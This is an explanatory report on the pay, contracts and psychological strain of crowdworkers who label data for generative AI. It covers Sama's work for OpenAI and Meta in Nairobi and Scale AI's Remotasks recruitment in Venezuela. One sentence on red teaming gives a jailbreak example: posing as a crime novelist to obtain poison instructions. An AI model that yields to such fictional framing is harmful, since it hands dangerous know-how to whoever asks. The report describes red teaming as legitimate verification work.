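# Working conditions of the crowdworkers who label data for generative AI, and the recruitment of vulnerable people

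## What data labelling for generative AI involves and who does it

Data labelling means adding human judgements to the material used to train or test an AI model. A judgement can be a tag on a photograph, a written answer to a question or a score for the model's output. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or code on request, depend on these judgements at nearly every stage of development. Companies hire crowdworkers in large numbers to supply them through small tasks. Some crowdworkers work at home through a website, and others work in an outsourcing company's office.

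Much of the work pays badly and can stop without notice, and some of it requires looking at violent or sexual material for hours. Some of the workers are refugees, prisoners or residents of countries in economic crisis. Critics call this exploitation. Companies and a fair number of the workers say it provides an income and flexible hours that the local labour market does not offer.

### The tasks

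Tagging is the oldest of the tasks. A labeller draws a box round every bicycle in a street photograph, or marks a customer's review as angry. Developers use tags mostly before training, to sort and describe the raw data. An image generator learns what a bicycle looks like from pictures that already have descriptions.

Labellers write example answers for a language model after it has learned to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. That first stage of training makes the model good at continuing a passage but not especially good at answering a question. A labeller therefore receives a request, such as to explain a mortgage to a fifteen-year-old, and writes the reply that a good assistant would give. The developer then trains the model further on many such pairs of requests and replies, which engineers call fine-tuning.

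The next step is usually ranking, in which the labeller sees two of the model's answers to the same question, such as one about a leaking tap, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual set-up, if the two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. The developer then adjusts the original model to favour high-scoring answers, so a choice that takes one labeller a few seconds influences replies to questions that no labeller saw.

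In safety rating, a labeller reads a chatbot's reply about painkillers, for example, and marks whether it recommends a dangerous dose. Developers use these ratings during development to train the model or a separate filter, and after release to check what the system is doing. In red teaming, labellers try to provoke bad outputs, for example by pretending to be writing a crime novel and asking for working instructions for a poison. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) classes red teaming as verification, the checking of a model's output. Most red teaming happens shortly before release.

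Crowdworkers are therefore involved before training, during development and after deployment, as *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) also observes. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes a cycle in which a model is used in new contexts, performs worse and again requires human work. Developers now also train models on material generated by other models, but according to the GIZ report, people still have to validate and refine it.

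### From the client to the worker

Clients, the AI developers and technology companies that order and use the labels, seldom employ the people who make them. They buy the labels from intermediaries. In two recent examples from SOMO, a Dutch centre for research on multinational companies, workers at GlobalLogic improved Google's Gemini models, and workers at Covalen in Dublin provide Meta with services that include AI training. Other outsourcing companies include Sama, CloudFactory and Teleperformance. Labelling platforms, which are websites that give tasks to registered workers, include Amazon Mechanical Turk, Appen, Clickworker and Microworkers. Microsoft has an internal platform, UHRS, but recruits workers for it through outside vendors.

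The comparison below follows GIZ's description of the two arrangements.

| | Office job at an outsourcing company | Account on a labelling platform |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Employee, mostly on a short contract | Independent contractor under the platform's terms |
| Pay | Wage, sometimes with a large bonus tied to targets | Piece rate, that is, pay per accepted task |
| Training | The company trains its staff, more so in firms that specialise in AI data | Often none; specialised platforms require training modules before better-paid tasks |
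| Control | Supervisors, cameras and software that times each item | Software that allocates tasks, scores the worker and decides on payment |
| Colleagues | A shared workplace, which makes organising easier | Scattered across countries |

Workers in both columns are subject to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign tasks, monitor work, set pay and suspend accounts. Those in offices also have a human supervisor.

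GIZ credits office jobs with marginally more stability, but they can still be insecure. Workers in Africa and Asia describe contracts of less than six months, and in Kenya employers deliberately set some contracts to expire before the worker qualified for regular benefits. Bonuses can make up 50 to 70 per cent of total pay, and a worker who misses a target may lose the bonus or work extra hours unpaid to meet the quota.

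*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* attributes conventional employers' use of terms like these to outsourcing itself, which lets the client benefit from the work without managing the workers or setting their wages, whichever kind of intermediary it uses. Further subcontractors make matters worse. Participants in GIZ's African consultation said that workers could not easily find out who was responsible for their wages, grievances or mental health.

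*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes most data workers as independent "work providers" on global platforms, and in many countries that status excludes them from minimum-wage law and social security. Treating workers as independent when the facts of the job make them employees in law is misclassification. A class action in the United States accuses Surge AI, a supplier of labelled data, of deliberately misclassifying workers, according to *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (The National, 2025).

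Clients also have more bargaining power than workers. In *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, a companion to their book on on-demand workers in the United States and India, Gray and Suri (2019) report that a tenth of the clients on Mechanical Turk post 98 to 99 per cent of the tasks. A worker who has a dispute with one of these large clients therefore has few others to work for.

### Labellers and moderators

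Content moderators review users' posts and decide what stays online, whereas data labellers' decisions go into a dataset. When a social media company trains an automatic filter on its moderators' decisions, those decisions also serve as labels. The same outsourcing companies often sell both moderation and labelling.

Much of what researchers know about psychological harm comes from moderators. GIZ covers moderators and labellers together as one workforce, but its strongest statements about trauma single out moderators. Those findings can't be assumed to apply to a person who outlines parked cars, though they are more relevant to some other labellers. The material a person has to look at, and for how long, is a better guide to the risk than the job title. Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labelled images since 2018 and is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, told AFP that labellers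 have to "zoom into the wounds of dead people" to trace their outlines, and that nobody provided mental health support.

### Who the workers are, and how many

According to GIZ, most data workers are between 20 and 35 and a large share have degrees, including many who could not get suitable work at home. India, the Philippines and Kenya are major centres. Venezuela and Argentina also supply many workers because of their long economic crises. People in the United States, Canada and Britain do the work too, more often as a second income.

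Pay also varies widely, from $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines to $100 for physicians, according to Cunningham (2026) in *Teaching AI to think*, an article for the payroll company Deel. Scale AI, another supplier of labelled data, commissioned a study from Oxford Economics that describes better-off workers. Scale AI reports that 84 per cent of the study's American respondents had at least a bachelor's degree and 94 per cent also had other work, studies or caring duties. By contrast, research for the ADM+S Centre in Australia, based on only ten interviews so far, describes digitally literate young people in China and Australia whom insecure labour markets and low social status have pushed into labelling.

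Nobody has a reliable count of all data labellers. The most widely circulated figure, 154 to 435 million, is a World Bank estimate of all online gig workers, though writers often misquote it as the number of data labellers. Fast Company notes that it includes software developers and data-entry clerks. *Working without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bases the lower bound on data from platforms' websites and web traffic, which gave 154 million registered workers outside China, and the upper bound on an online survey in 17 countries. Only 132.5 million of the 435 million do gig work as a main activity. The rest are secondary or marginal workers. The World Bank defines marginal workers as those who do gig work for under ten hours a week and get less than a quarter of their income from it.

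Direct counts of labellers are scarce and narrow. Cunningham puts the number of "AI trainers" at more than 70,000 across some 600 organisations at the end of 2025, but this may cover only people hired through Deel. AFP gives no calculation for its figure of "millions", which is plausible if it includes everyone who has ever completed a few tasks. The number who make a living from the work must be much smaller, because Gray and Suri found that a core of "always-on" workers does 80 per cent of the tasks. They also found that three quarters of Mechanical Turk workers were active on other platforms, so adding up the platforms' registration figures would count many people more than once.

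### The charge that companies seek out vulnerable people

In 2023, Solaiman and colleagues accused companies of intentionally employing crowdworkers with few labour protections, including refugees, incarcerated people and people in severe economic hardship. They cite a 2019 news report about prisoners in Finland who label data.

In this report, a vulnerable worker is someone whose poverty, legal status or confinement makes it hard to refuse the work, leave it or seek redress. Educated people can be vulnerable too. An engineer in a country with few jobs may be less free to quit than a teacher in Ohio who labels text in the evenings. Low pay alone does not make a worker vulnerable if other work is available.

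People in all of these groups have done labelling, but the word "intentionally" is harder to support because it can mean different things. Some outsourcing companies openly set out to hire disadvantaged people, a practice the industry calls impact sourcing and presents as a way to reduce poverty. Other companies look for low wages and light regulation, and end up hiring people with few alternatives. A company might also choose people *because* they cannot complain, but proving that would require evidence of motive from inside the company. Solaiman and colleagues later revised the text for an Oxford handbook and removed the accusation from the section on labour, which states that protections and pay vary.

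The 2023 text also alleges that companies underpay workers or refuse to pay them for finished work, and cites two books. One is *Ghost Work*, by Gray and Suri, who ran a national survey with the Pew Research Center in which 30 per cent of on-demand workers reported not being paid for work they had done. The other is *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg et al., 2018), a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO) that surveyed workers on five platforms in 2017. Almost nine in ten had at some point had work rejected or payment refused.

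Nearly all respondents had had work rejected, but clients rejected about 1 or 2 per cent of work on Mechanical Turk, 10 per cent on Microworkers and 15 per cent on Clickworker. Workers considered many of these rejections fair. Of the respondents, 12 per cent thought all of their rejections were justifiable, 32 per cent thought most were, 50 per cent only some and 6 per cent none.

Work can be rejected unfairly without anybody intending it. Berg et al. describe a client who gives the same task to three workers and uses software to compare the results. If two answers agree, the software rejects the third, even when that answer is correct. The worker gets no reason and no pay, and the client may keep the work. The worker's rating also drops. Clients on Mechanical Turk commonly demand an approval rate of at least 95 per cent, and Microworkers bars people from jobs for 30 days if their approval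 rate falls below 75 per cent. Appealing over a task worth a few cents takes longer than the task did.

The two books support fairly well the claims about unpaid work and workers' lack of recourse. They do not show that companies target refugees or prisoners, and they describe ordinary platform workers in the years before the boom in generative AI. Only 7 per cent of the ILO's respondents were dissatisfied with crowdwork overall, though most wanted fairer pay. Nonpayment seems to have persisted. In Allwork.Space's *Report finds widespread worker exploitation in online gig economy* (2025), the share of online gig workers who had not been paid for completed work was again nearly a third.

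### Effective hourly pay

Rejections and waiting time make the advertised rate for a task a poor guide to earnings. A better measure is effective hourly pay:

effective hourly pay = money received ÷ all hours spent, including searching, training and rejected work

Rejected tasks and unpaid time can cut a labeller's hourly pay by more than half. For example, a labeller who completes 40 tasks at $0.10 each in an hour and a half would earn $4.00, or $2.67 an hour. If the client rejects 8 of the tasks, and the labeller has spent another hour looking for work and taking an unpaid qualification test, the pay falls to $3.20 for 2.5 hours, or $1.28 an hour. The unpaid hour has the larger effect, since it alone would lower the rate to $1.60, compared with $2.13 for the rejections alone.

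The example is harsher than average. In the 2017 survey, Berg et al. found that workers earned a mean of $4.43 an hour counting only paid time and $3.31 counting unpaid time as well. They count work on rejected tasks as unpaid time. Including unpaid time lowered the median from $3.00 to $2.16 overall and from $1.60 to $1.01 on Microworkers. Among American workers on Mechanical Turk, 48 per cent earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour counting only paid time, and 64 per cent did counting unpaid time as well.

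The same survey is the source of the often-repeated figure of 20 unpaid minutes "every hour", the wording used in the World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020). The drop of about a quarter in mean pay fits 20 unpaid minutes on top of each paid hour better than 20 minutes out of each hour worked.

These figures are workers' own estimates for a typical week. Berg et al. also cite a study that used a browser plug-in to record the activity of some 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers. Median earnings were around $2 an hour when unpaid time was included, and only 4 per cent of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour.

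Whether $1.28 is low pay also depends on where the worker lives. In 2017, Indian workers on Mechanical Turk averaged $2.53 an hour and Americans $6.54. Adjusted for local prices, the Indians earned 1.3 times as much as the Americans on average, and the medians were almost equal. But the Indians were better educated and more experienced, and when Berg et al. compared similar workers, the Americans earned 36 per cent more, even after adjusting for local prices.

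## Sama's work for OpenAI and Meta in Nairobi

Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, employed labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India for clients such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its Nairobi staff worked in an office for a monthly salary rather than a piece rate. Their conditions became a public issue in January 2023, when TIME published Perrigo's (2023) investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, which described what some of them had read for OpenAI.

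### The toxicity filter

OpenAI needed the labels for a filter. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to remove such passages from the training data by hand, so OpenAI built a second model to recognise them.

People marked passages that contained sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, and the model learned from these examples which word patterns to look for in new text. OpenAI confirmed that it built the resulting tool into ChatGPT, where it could block toxic answers before users saw them, and that the work also helped remove toxic text from training data.

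The examples had to resemble the worst material on the internet, or the filter would have missed such material. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail. The two companies had signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided around three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

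Some passages were hard to classify as well as unpleasant to read. In March 2022 a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the rape victim later seemed to respond willingly. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

### Quotas, pay and counselling

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who asked to remain anonymous. Sama disputed much of what they said.

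| | Workers' accounts and TIME's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $1.44 for junior labellers, up to $2 for quality analysts | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four; two had only group sessions on offer | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

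The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A labeller would have a little over two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. Labelling 250 is feasible only if most of the passages were short. Sama may have been citing a formal target while the workers described what supervisors expected in practice, but Perrigo cites no record that would settle the question.

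The evidence on pay is stronger. Junior labellers, who made up most of the three teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also received about $70 a month because of the explicit content, and commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. Sama gave TIME hourly figures of $1.46 and $3.74, but would not say which jobs paid close to the higher one. ICCR, a coalition of investors, cites the Wall Street Journal for a range between the same two figures, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

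Kenya has no universal minimum wage. The minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than a junior labeller took home even after exceeding every target. The gap was probably smaller than it looks, because the labellers' figure is after tax and minimum wages normally apply before tax.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said that the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, but it gave no breakdown.

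OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It had understood that workers could get one-to-one counselling and opt out of any work without penalty, and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. Workers' accounts contradict at least the claim about counselling, and one worker said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. If opting out meant moving to another project, workers would also have lost the bonus for explicit content, which was about 40 per cent of basic salary.

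All four workers told Perrigo that the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions after reading about the sexual abuse of an animal in front of a child. Their accounts show that Sama's counselling failed some of the workers it was meant to help, but four people out of about 36 are too few to show how common such injuries were, especially as people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a journalist.

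### Why the contract ended early

Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months earlier than planned. In February, it had begun a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. A billing document lists a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. Some were labeled C4, OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

According to Sama, its agreement with OpenAI did not mention illegal content, and OpenAI sent instructions that mentioned it only after work had started. Staff in East Africa objected. Sama then stopped the pilot, gave notice that it would end its other OpenAI projects and dismissed the employees who had failed to vet the request properly. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said it had never wanted C4 material. It also said it had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what was in them.

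At a meeting in late February, human resources staff gave the labellers a different reason, that Sama no longer wanted to expose employees to such content. Four employees said that managers had also cited bad publicity. On 14 February, TIME had published an article about Sama's content moderators for Facebook, who watched executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work".

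That date fits the workers' account well, but it does not rule out Sama's, because the image pilot took place the same month. The two problems may have reinforced each other.

Most of the labellers moved to projects that paid less and had no bonus for explicit content, and the others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that the staff responded to the announcement by saying, "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." OpenAI later said the contracts were worth about $150,000 over the course of the partnership.

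### Impact sourcing and the Nairobi trial

Sama deliberately hired disadvantaged people and said so publicly. Its registered name includes the words "Impact Sourcing", and TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that it marketed itself as an ethical employer that provided living wages, medical cover and mental health support. Sama claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Its stated aim in hiring disadvantaged people was to raise their incomes, and Perrigo reports no evidence that it chose them because they would find it hard to complain.

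A count of people helped doesn't show how they would have fared without the help. To estimate this, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) ran a randomised trial in partnership with Sama, reported in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. The participants were applicants to Sama's free training course, which it advertised through organisations in Nairobi's low-income settlements. The course ran five hours a day for ten days and covered basic digital skills, labelling and job search. Applicants had to be between 18 and 35, speak English and hold a high school certificate, so the course excluded the least educated. Those in the trial were 24 on average, half were women, and about 60 per cent were unemployed.

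The researchers assigned 1,115 applicants at random to three groups:

- 281 people received neither training nor a job referral (the control group).
- 286 people received the training only.
- 548 people received the training and a referral for a job at Sama, though they still had to pass its interviews.

The last group is the largest because Sama won a big contract during the trial and for three months needed every trainee as a potential employee. Interviewers phoned the participants after about 16 months and again after about two and a half years. The response rate in the referral group was some 30 percentage points lower in the first round because people with jobs were harder to reach, so the later results are more reliable.

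Atkin and colleagues estimated the effects with a regression of this form:

outcome = β₁ × training only + β₂ × training and referral + γ × outcome at the start + month effects + error

Each of the first two variables is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everybody else. β₂ is therefore the average difference between the referral group and the control group, after adjusting for people's starting position and for the months in which they enrolled and answered the survey. These were the results for the referral group after two and a half years:

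| | Control group average | Difference in the referral group |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, everyone | 13,440 shillings | +4,973 (37%) |
| Monthly earnings, men | 17,219 shillings | +4,398 (26%) |
| Monthly earnings, women | 10,214 shillings | +6,146 (60%) |
| Unemployment, everyone | 30% | −10.4 percentage points |
| Unemployment, men | 23.6% | −10.1 percentage points |
| Unemployment, women | 35.4% | −11.2 percentage points |
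| Weekly hours, everyone | 27.3 | +6.0 (22%) |

These averages include everyone who received a referral, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama. If the whole effect came from the job, the gain for each person hired was about twice as large, or roughly 10,000 shillings a month. Hours rose by 22 per cent and earnings by 37 per cent, so earnings per hour rose by only about 12 per cent, and more than half of the gain came from working more hours.

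The pandemic inflated the result somewhat, because Sama's staff could work from home during the 2020 restrictions, while the control group's earnings fell sharply. Among people interviewed before the restrictions, the gain in earnings was about 27 per cent.

Women's earnings gain was far larger than men's in percentage terms, partly because women in the control group earned so little. The difference between the two gains in shillings is well within the margin of error. Women with a referral still earned slightly less on average than men in the control group. The effect on unemployment was nearly the same for both sexes.

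Training without a referral did not produce a clear gain. After 16 months, this group was doing slightly worse than the control group on one measure of earnings, perhaps because its members were holding out for technical jobs they could not get. The men later recovered, while the estimates for women remained slightly below those of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

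Atkin and colleagues describe Sama's pay as generous, at about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. It averaged $301 a month including benefits, or $1.52 an hour over 22 nine-hour shifts. That is the same as the minimum wage for receptionists, which Perrigo used to suggest that the OpenAI labellers' pay was low. Kenya's minimum wages vary by occupation, so whether Sama's pay looks generous or low depends largely on which one it is compared with.

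The trial provides almost no information about harmful content. It ran from 2016 to 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, so it ended before the OpenAI contract began. Atkin and colleagues describe the work as tagging images and classifying data for clients such as Google and Walmart. They did not record what material people saw or test for symptoms of trauma. Life satisfaction rose by half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, but that is an average for people who mostly tagged ordinary images, so it is a poor guide to the effect of reading about child abuse all week. The researchers did ask unemployed people whether a health condition was keeping them out of work, but that question would miss anyone who had nightmares and kept the job.

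### Whether a job that beats the alternatives can be exploitative

The trial is good evidence for a common defence of low-paid outsourcing. Defenders argue that people take these jobs because they have nothing better, and the client gets its labels, so both sides gain. Critics who drive the client away, they say, destroy an income without replacing it. They add that a company that hires in Nairobi for $1.40 an hour has done more for people there than one that never hires there, so it seems odd to condemn only the company that hires.

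Much of this is true of Sama. A random draw decided who got a referral, so the gain in earnings can't be explained by Sama choosing people who would have done well anyway. The labellers' objection to losing the OpenAI work is also evidence, because they had read the material for months and knew what the job was like.

A deal can leave both sides better off and still be exploitative. Suppose a motorist is stranded in a snowstorm and the only tow-truck driver for miles asks $2,000 for a tow that normally costs $100. The motorist is better off paying than freezing, but the driver has still taken unfair advantage. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), called such deals mutually advantageous exploitation. The wrong is in how the two sides divide the gain, so showing that the weaker side gained something does not answer the charge of exploitation.

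This is a serious problem for the defence, because the worse people's alternatives are, the lower the wage that still improves on them. Most applicants in the trial had no job at the start, so almost any wage would have been an improvement, and terms much worse than Sama's would also pass the test. The trial can't show whether the division was fair, because it compared a job at Sama with no referral to Sama. That would require comparing the job with the same job on better terms.

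People disagree about what counts as fair pay. Wertheimer's benchmark was the price that informed buyers and sellers would reach in a competitive market. Sama's pay might well meet it, because the competitive wage is low in a city with many unemployed school-leavers. People who think full-time work should cover a decent standard of living, or that pay should reflect what the work is worth to the client, would ask for more.

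The gap between $12.50 and $1.32 does not show whether Sama could have paid more, since nobody outside the company knows how much of it was left after costs. OpenAI, however, could have paid for much better terms on this contract without any risk to the jobs. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 pays for 12,000 hours of work. An extra $1.50 for each of those hours would have roughly doubled a junior labeller's pay and cost about $18,000 before taxes. When TIME published its investigation, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion. A general rise in wages across the industry might send some labelling to cheaper countries, but that does not justify the terms of this one small contract.

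The defence also assumes that the worker gains, which is uncertain for the OpenAI labellers. An extra $70 a month may not make up for recurring visions, and a worker can't easily judge that risk in advance. A right to stop without losing money would have made their consent more convincing, as would counselling they had time to attend.

In May 2024, ICCR reports, 97 Kenyan labellers, moderators and other AI workers wrote to President Biden that their conditions amounted to "modern-day slavery". If slavery means that people cannot leave, Sama's office does not fit that description, since about a quarter of the people it hired from the trial's referral group had left by the last interview. Exploitation requires much less than slavery, and the OpenAI contract is a plausible case of it on any view that ties fair pay to need or to the client's means. The charge is weaker for ordinary image tagging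 at Sama, because the gains are well documented and the work is less harmful. It does not follow in either case that the client should have left, since the labellers had reason to want better terms and the cancellation made their terms worse.

### Meta's smart glasses and the redundancies of 2026

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all work on language, and concentrate on labelling images and video. It did not renew a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, which eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 1,500 Sama staff were still to go on labelling data for Meta, Facebook's parent company.

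On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that annotators in Nairobi were reviewing video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Some of the footage was intimate. The glasses have a camera and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. According to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*, the annotators labelled footage to improve the assistant.

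The annotators said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. WeeTracker's *Meta's Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026) also lists credit card details. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," said one worker quoted by Fortune (2026). Another thought the people in the videos did not know they were recording. That worker feared losing everything if the employer found out about the interview, according to an extract in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See While Using Meta's AI* (2026).

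Accounts differ on how far users had agreed to this. Fortune describes people who opt in to sharing data for AI training, while WeeTracker reports that the Swedish investigation found users could not switch off the AI feature that collected the data. Meta replied that it applies privacy filters to footage before contractors review some of it. The workers' descriptions suggest that the filters miss a good deal.

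On 16 April, seven weeks after the Swedish report, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi. Most of them had worked on a contract that Meta had formally ended. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* quotes Sama as calling it a "major engagement". Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to keep the contract. Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said that changes in client programmes were standard in the industry, and TechCabal reports that the company promised counselling and help with the transition.

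Meta said it cancelled the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, a claim Sama rejected, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. The article suggests that the workers lost their jobs because some of them had talked to journalists. The timing makes this plausible, but no published document shows that it was Meta's motive. The two explanations may overlap if Meta's standards include confidentiality.

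The workers had six days' notice, according to The Next Web. The trial's results are somewhat encouraging for them, because people who had left Sama by the last interview still earned considerably more than the control group. But those people had left at different times, and some probably had a better job to go to. In April 2026, more than a thousand people with similar skills began looking for work in the same city at once.

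Impact sourcing had made the workers' incomes depend on a single client that did not employ them and could end the arrangement. Sama said in April that it would continue its other annotation work and its testing of AI models. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that by November Sama was liquidating its assets and blamed lawsuits.

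## Remotasks and piece-rate labelling in countries in economic crisis

Scale AI launched the labelling platform Remotasks in 2017 to build a worldwide pool of cheap contractors. They worked at home or in internet cafés for a piece rate, whereas Sama's labellers in Nairobi had a monthly salary and a manager in the same building. Scale AI recruited first in the Philippines and Kenya. In 2019 it turned to Venezuela, where hyperinflation had destroyed the value of local wages and people badly needed dollars.

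Much of the early work was for self-driving cars. Labellers outlined pedestrians, trees and road markings in video and in lidar scans, the three-dimensional maps that a car's laser sensors produce. By 2022 OpenAI was a client of Scale, and by 2024 Remotasks also offered copywriting and AI model training, according to NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site* (2024).

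### From sign-up to payment

NTV Kenya quotes a rule from the Remotasks website: "You're paid per accepted task." Under this rule, labellers bore most of the cost of website crashes, confusing instructions and slow afternoons, which an employer who pays by the hour would bear.

Labellers had to complete training before they could earn money. For MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), a reporter in Venezuela opened a Remotasks account to check what workers had said. She read pages of technical instructions and completed a timed tutorial. Three mistakes seemed to send her back to the instructions. After two hours, which included 20 tasks priced at a cent each, she had earned 11 cents. Matt Park, Scale's senior vice-president of operations, said Venezuelans averaged a little over 90 cents an hour. Both figures can be true, since beginners are slow and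 the reporter's two hours included the tutorial.

The researcher Julian Posada interviewed 38 labellers in 2021, nearly all of them Venezuelans. Posada's paper, *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, gives the three platforms they used invented names, so the findings show how such platforms worked but can't be attributed to Remotasks. Labellers weren't paid for the tests they had to pass before starting some tasks, or for the training with company coaches that one platform also required.

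Workers were also not paid for the time they spent waiting for tasks, which could appear at any hour and disappear within seconds. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works on the rival platform Appen, told MIT Technology Review that she left an alarm on at night to wake her when a task arrived. She once missed a $100 task because she had gone for a walk. In bad weeks she made $6 to $8, less than the $10 Appen required for a withdrawal.

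On Remotasks, one labeller usually made a first pass and another reviewed it, and pay depended on speed and accuracy. The platforms in Posada's study also slipped in items that the client had already labelled. If a labeller's answer differed from the client's, the software barred that person from the task without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. Checks like these catch people who click at random, but they also exclude honest labellers when the instructions are unclear or the client is wrong. One of Fuentes's tasks showed a satellite image of a forest with a key reading "tree" and "not trees", and the client rejected every answer she tried.

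Power cuts are routine in Venezuela, and workers said an outage during a task could erase their work and the pay for it. Park replied that the platform saved work automatically.

Scale paid in dollars but had trouble getting money into Venezuela, and at one point it switched from PayPal to AirTM, a digital wallet. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) describes what happened to such payments next. AirTM took a 1.25 per cent commission, and its currency worked only inside AirTM. Many shops did not accept it, so labellers looked for a broker to change it into bolivars, often through private chat groups that charged for membership. The exchange rate moved during the day. One labeller gave the example of a dollar that costs 2,800 bolivars at nine in the morning and 3,000 at one in the afternoon, which means that anyone holding bolivars for those four hours would lose about 7 per cent of their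 money.

Labellers could also lose their accounts, along with any money they had not yet withdrawn. Appen suspended Fuentes for "dishonest answers", then confirmed this was an administrative error, but she had to plead for months before it reinstated her. Identity checks also put accounts at risk. A Black labeller in Posada's study waited a month for a wallet company to verify his face while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts. Posada reports that the facial recognition software was less accurate for people with darker skin.

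### How Scale recruited in Venezuela

Venezuela's economy depended on oil and collapsed after the price fell in 2014. By 2021 output was down 80 per cent from 2013 and inflation was 2,348 per cent. The country also had many engineers, cheap internet access and free electricity, and the government had once handed out laptops to schoolchildren. Florian Alexander Schmidt, a German researcher who studies the industry, told MIT Technology Review that this mixture of poverty and good infrastructure made the boom in labelling possible.

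Labellers earned $15 to $60 a week and about $20 on average, according to *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), while workers put the minimum wage at around $1 a month in March 2021. On those figures, the average labeller earned more than 80 times the minimum wage, but this is a poor comparison because nobody could live on the minimum wage. A labeller who lived with three relatives told Posada that food alone cost about $50 a week.

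Platform work was the main source of income for three quarters of Venezuela's data workers, and they spent most of the money on necessities, according to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), which compares Venezuela with Argentina and Brazil. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that over half had a university degree.

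Two other platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, benefited before Scale did. Schmidt estimates that 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with them by mid-2018 and made up 75 per cent of their workers. Scale then noticed more sign-ups from Venezuela and began to recruit there aggressively, with referral codes and a social media campaign that led people to expect a lot of money. The training material included an animation of a woman showering in dollar bills.

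In early 2020 Scale created a web page inviting Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, which offered more training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. Scale said it wanted to help people through a historic hardship, while MIT Technology Review says that executives saw a chance to turn one of the world's cheapest labour markets into a hub for lidar work. Scale may have had both motives, but either way it deliberately recruited people in severe economic hardship, as Solaiman and colleagues alleged of the industry. It did not necessarily recruit them because they would find it hard to complain.

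### How the terms changed, and what happened to people who complained

Remotasks Plus lasted about a year. A few months after it began, Scale stopped paying for time above 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021, and in April it closed the programme and moved everyone back to the ordinary piece-rate platform. Scale told workers that Remotasks Plus had been an experiment that was now over. Afterwards, some labellers spent hours on tasks and received a fraction of the listed price.

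The best evidence on the programme comes from Remotasks itself. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro's *How do platforms pay data workers?* uses a company dataset that covers the hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments of every Venezuelan participant, so the evidence doesn't depend on who was willing to talk to a researcher. The programme was attractive enough that its workforce grew throughout 2020, and for many people the work went from a sideline to their main source of income. But the researchers found that the criteria for bonuses, penalties and extra hours were unclear. Participation fell in 2021, partly because conditions had worsened.

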